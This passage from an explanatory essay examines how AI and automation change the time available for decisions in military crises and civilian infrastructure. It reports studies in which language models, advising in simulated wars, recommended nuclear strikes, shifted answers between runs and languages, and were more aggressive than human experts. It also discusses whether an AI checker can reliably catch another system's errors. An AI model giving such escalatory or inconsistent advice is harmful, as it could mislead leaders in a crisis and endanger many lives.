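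Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a small risk on each turn adds up over a game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at some point in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below what Payne found, so the rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent who hits back and from the way Payne set up the contest.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three of them chose those options more often when the prompt included sentences that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Advice that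 changes with the language of the question, or from one run to the next, is hard to trust in a crisis.

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), compared national security experts with models playing those experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario.

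None of this shows what would happen if AI commanded real weapons, and few people propose that. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues used fixed options to make answers easy to compare, and say the format isn't meant to reproduce real use. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested in both studies.

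The studies are more informative about advice. Payne pointed out that strategists already consult such models, and RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* includes one contributor's prediction that their main effect will be on how people think about escalation. A leader could have a whole afternoon to decide and spend it reading options written by a model that never suggests a concession, so the delay would do less good.

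### Why physical conflict may stay slower

Armies face logistical delays that hackers don't. Their machines need fuel, batteries, spare parts and people to reload the launchers. An attacker who wants to hold ground also has to bring people and supplies forward, which takes days no matter how capable the software is. These needs may weaken, since ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a second-hand account of another RAND study, reports that military robots could sit in storage for years like missiles, with only occasional tests. That would reduce the cost of keeping a large force ready, but an army would still have to transport it to the war.

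The most important source of delay is the difficulty of destroying nuclear-armed submarines at sea. An enemy must find a submarine, identify it, track it and bring a weapon within range, which Horowitz and colleagues say can take hours or even days. To disarm a country, it must do this to every such submarine at nearly the same time. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues doubted that swarms of cheap underwater drones could manage this, because small drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and can't easily send data through water. AI has improved greatly since then, but water still impedes communication. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can probably still wait before responding to an attack, even after losing aircraft to a swarm.

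Commanders also like to be in control. General Robin Rand, who ran the American bomber and missile forces, said in 2016 of a new nuclear-capable bomber, "I like the man in the loop." In experiments, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. However, the Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a semi-automated system meant to retaliate if a first strike had killed its leaders. But the Soviet Union, too, feared it might not survive long enough to respond.

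Machines can also give people more time. Leaders could use software that sorts satellite images and drone video to learn sooner whether an attack is coming. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the chance that they were real at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. The alarm was false, but a second, independent source would have been a better safeguard than his instinct.

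In the example of the two neighbours, faster preparation gave one country 25 more minutes by taking 25 from the other. But if both cut the time they need to notice an attack from 5 minutes to 1, both gain 4 minutes. So faster warning systems, and faster defences that only stop incoming attacks, give a country more time. Faster strike forces do so only until the rival catches up.

### Civilian robots and infrastructure

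Most machines that AI will run, such as warehouse robots and programs that control water networks, face no rival who will strike first, so their owners usually have time to test them and can switch them off. The firebreak and doubt about an attacker hardly matter for these machines unless somebody hacks them.

Reversibility matters because some physical harm cannot be undone. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement when it is unsure, but a car that stops in the fast lane may kill someone. Copies of the same software can also fail together. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the International Date Line, because they shared a software fault. If a million household robots received a faulty update in one night, they could fail together as the computers of CrowdStrike's customers did, and their moving parts could cause physical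 harm.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much to delegate to AI in software security: how serious an action's consequences are, whether they can be reversed, how urgent the action is, whether anyone can check it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. These criteria also apply well to physical machines. Closing a valve in a chemical plant may be urgent and easy to check, yet hard to reverse if the contents solidify in the pipe. The criteria don't settle whether to delegate that decision, but they show that urgency alone is a poor reason to do so.

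### Putting delay back on purpose

People can try to build new delays where the natural ones are gone. The simplest substitute is to deliberate beforehand. Devitt, who proposed advance control directives for weapons, reasons that people can train their reflexes to be faster but can't speed up careful ethical thought, so they have to do it before the fighting starts. For the border post, a directive might let the guns fire at drones that have crossed the line but forbid firing at anything with a crew. This would have prevented the worst mistake in the example. The commander would still have no guidance on a second swarm unless the people who wrote the directive had thought of one.

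A government might instead have a second AI check the first, since a machine can review a decision in milliseconds. Ghanem's work on software explains why the checker may catch fewer mistakes than expected. Suppose a weapon's software makes a dangerous choice in 1% of situations and the checker misses 10% of mistakes in general. If the two fail independently, one mistake gets through in every 1,000 situations. But if both were trained on similar data, the checker may fail in the same situations as the weapon. If it misses 60% of the weapon's mistakes, six get through in every 1,000 situations. Ghanem suggests measuring how much more often the checker misses the weapon's mistakes than mistakes in general, instead of assuming that software from a different supplier will fail independently. Researchers have found correlated errors among language models, but nobody has published such a figure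 for weapons.

Little is lost when a safe default works. A drone that loses contact, for example, can fly home or land. But safe defaults can fail, as one did when an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011. Whether the default is to act or to hold back matters even more. According to former Soviet officers, the Perimeter system would wait between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt, then retaliate if none came. That delay was deliberate and longer than most in nuclear planning, but a broken radio could have led to retaliation just as the death of the country's leaders could.

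Crisis hotlines can help a government learn whether the other side acted deliberately, which radar can't show. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a hotline only works if somebody answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a willing minister may need half an hour to find out what his own drones have just done, so a hotline would be of no use to the commander at the border post, though it could help his government decide about the trucks.

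Two countries might copy the trading halts used by stock exchanges, promising that after any exchange of fire their automatic systems will stop firing for ten minutes, except against weapons already in flight. This promise would be hard to verify because neither side can inspect the other's software, and an engineer could remove the pause in seconds. A country that secretly kept shooting would gain an advantage.

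Distance is easier to check, because radar can measure it. If both countries kept armed drones 20 kilometres from the disputed line, a swarm would have to fly 24 kilometres to reach the post. With a radar of that range, the commander would have 600 − 60 − 90 = 450 seconds instead of 150, and the drones would already have broken a rule before he had to decide. This works only against slow machines, since a missile at 300 metres per second would cover the same 24 kilometres in 80 seconds.

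Some precautions don't need the other side's agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a war game run by Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China rejected or later broke them, because the rules would still make accidents less likely. Shugart also pointed out that existing agreements require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout.
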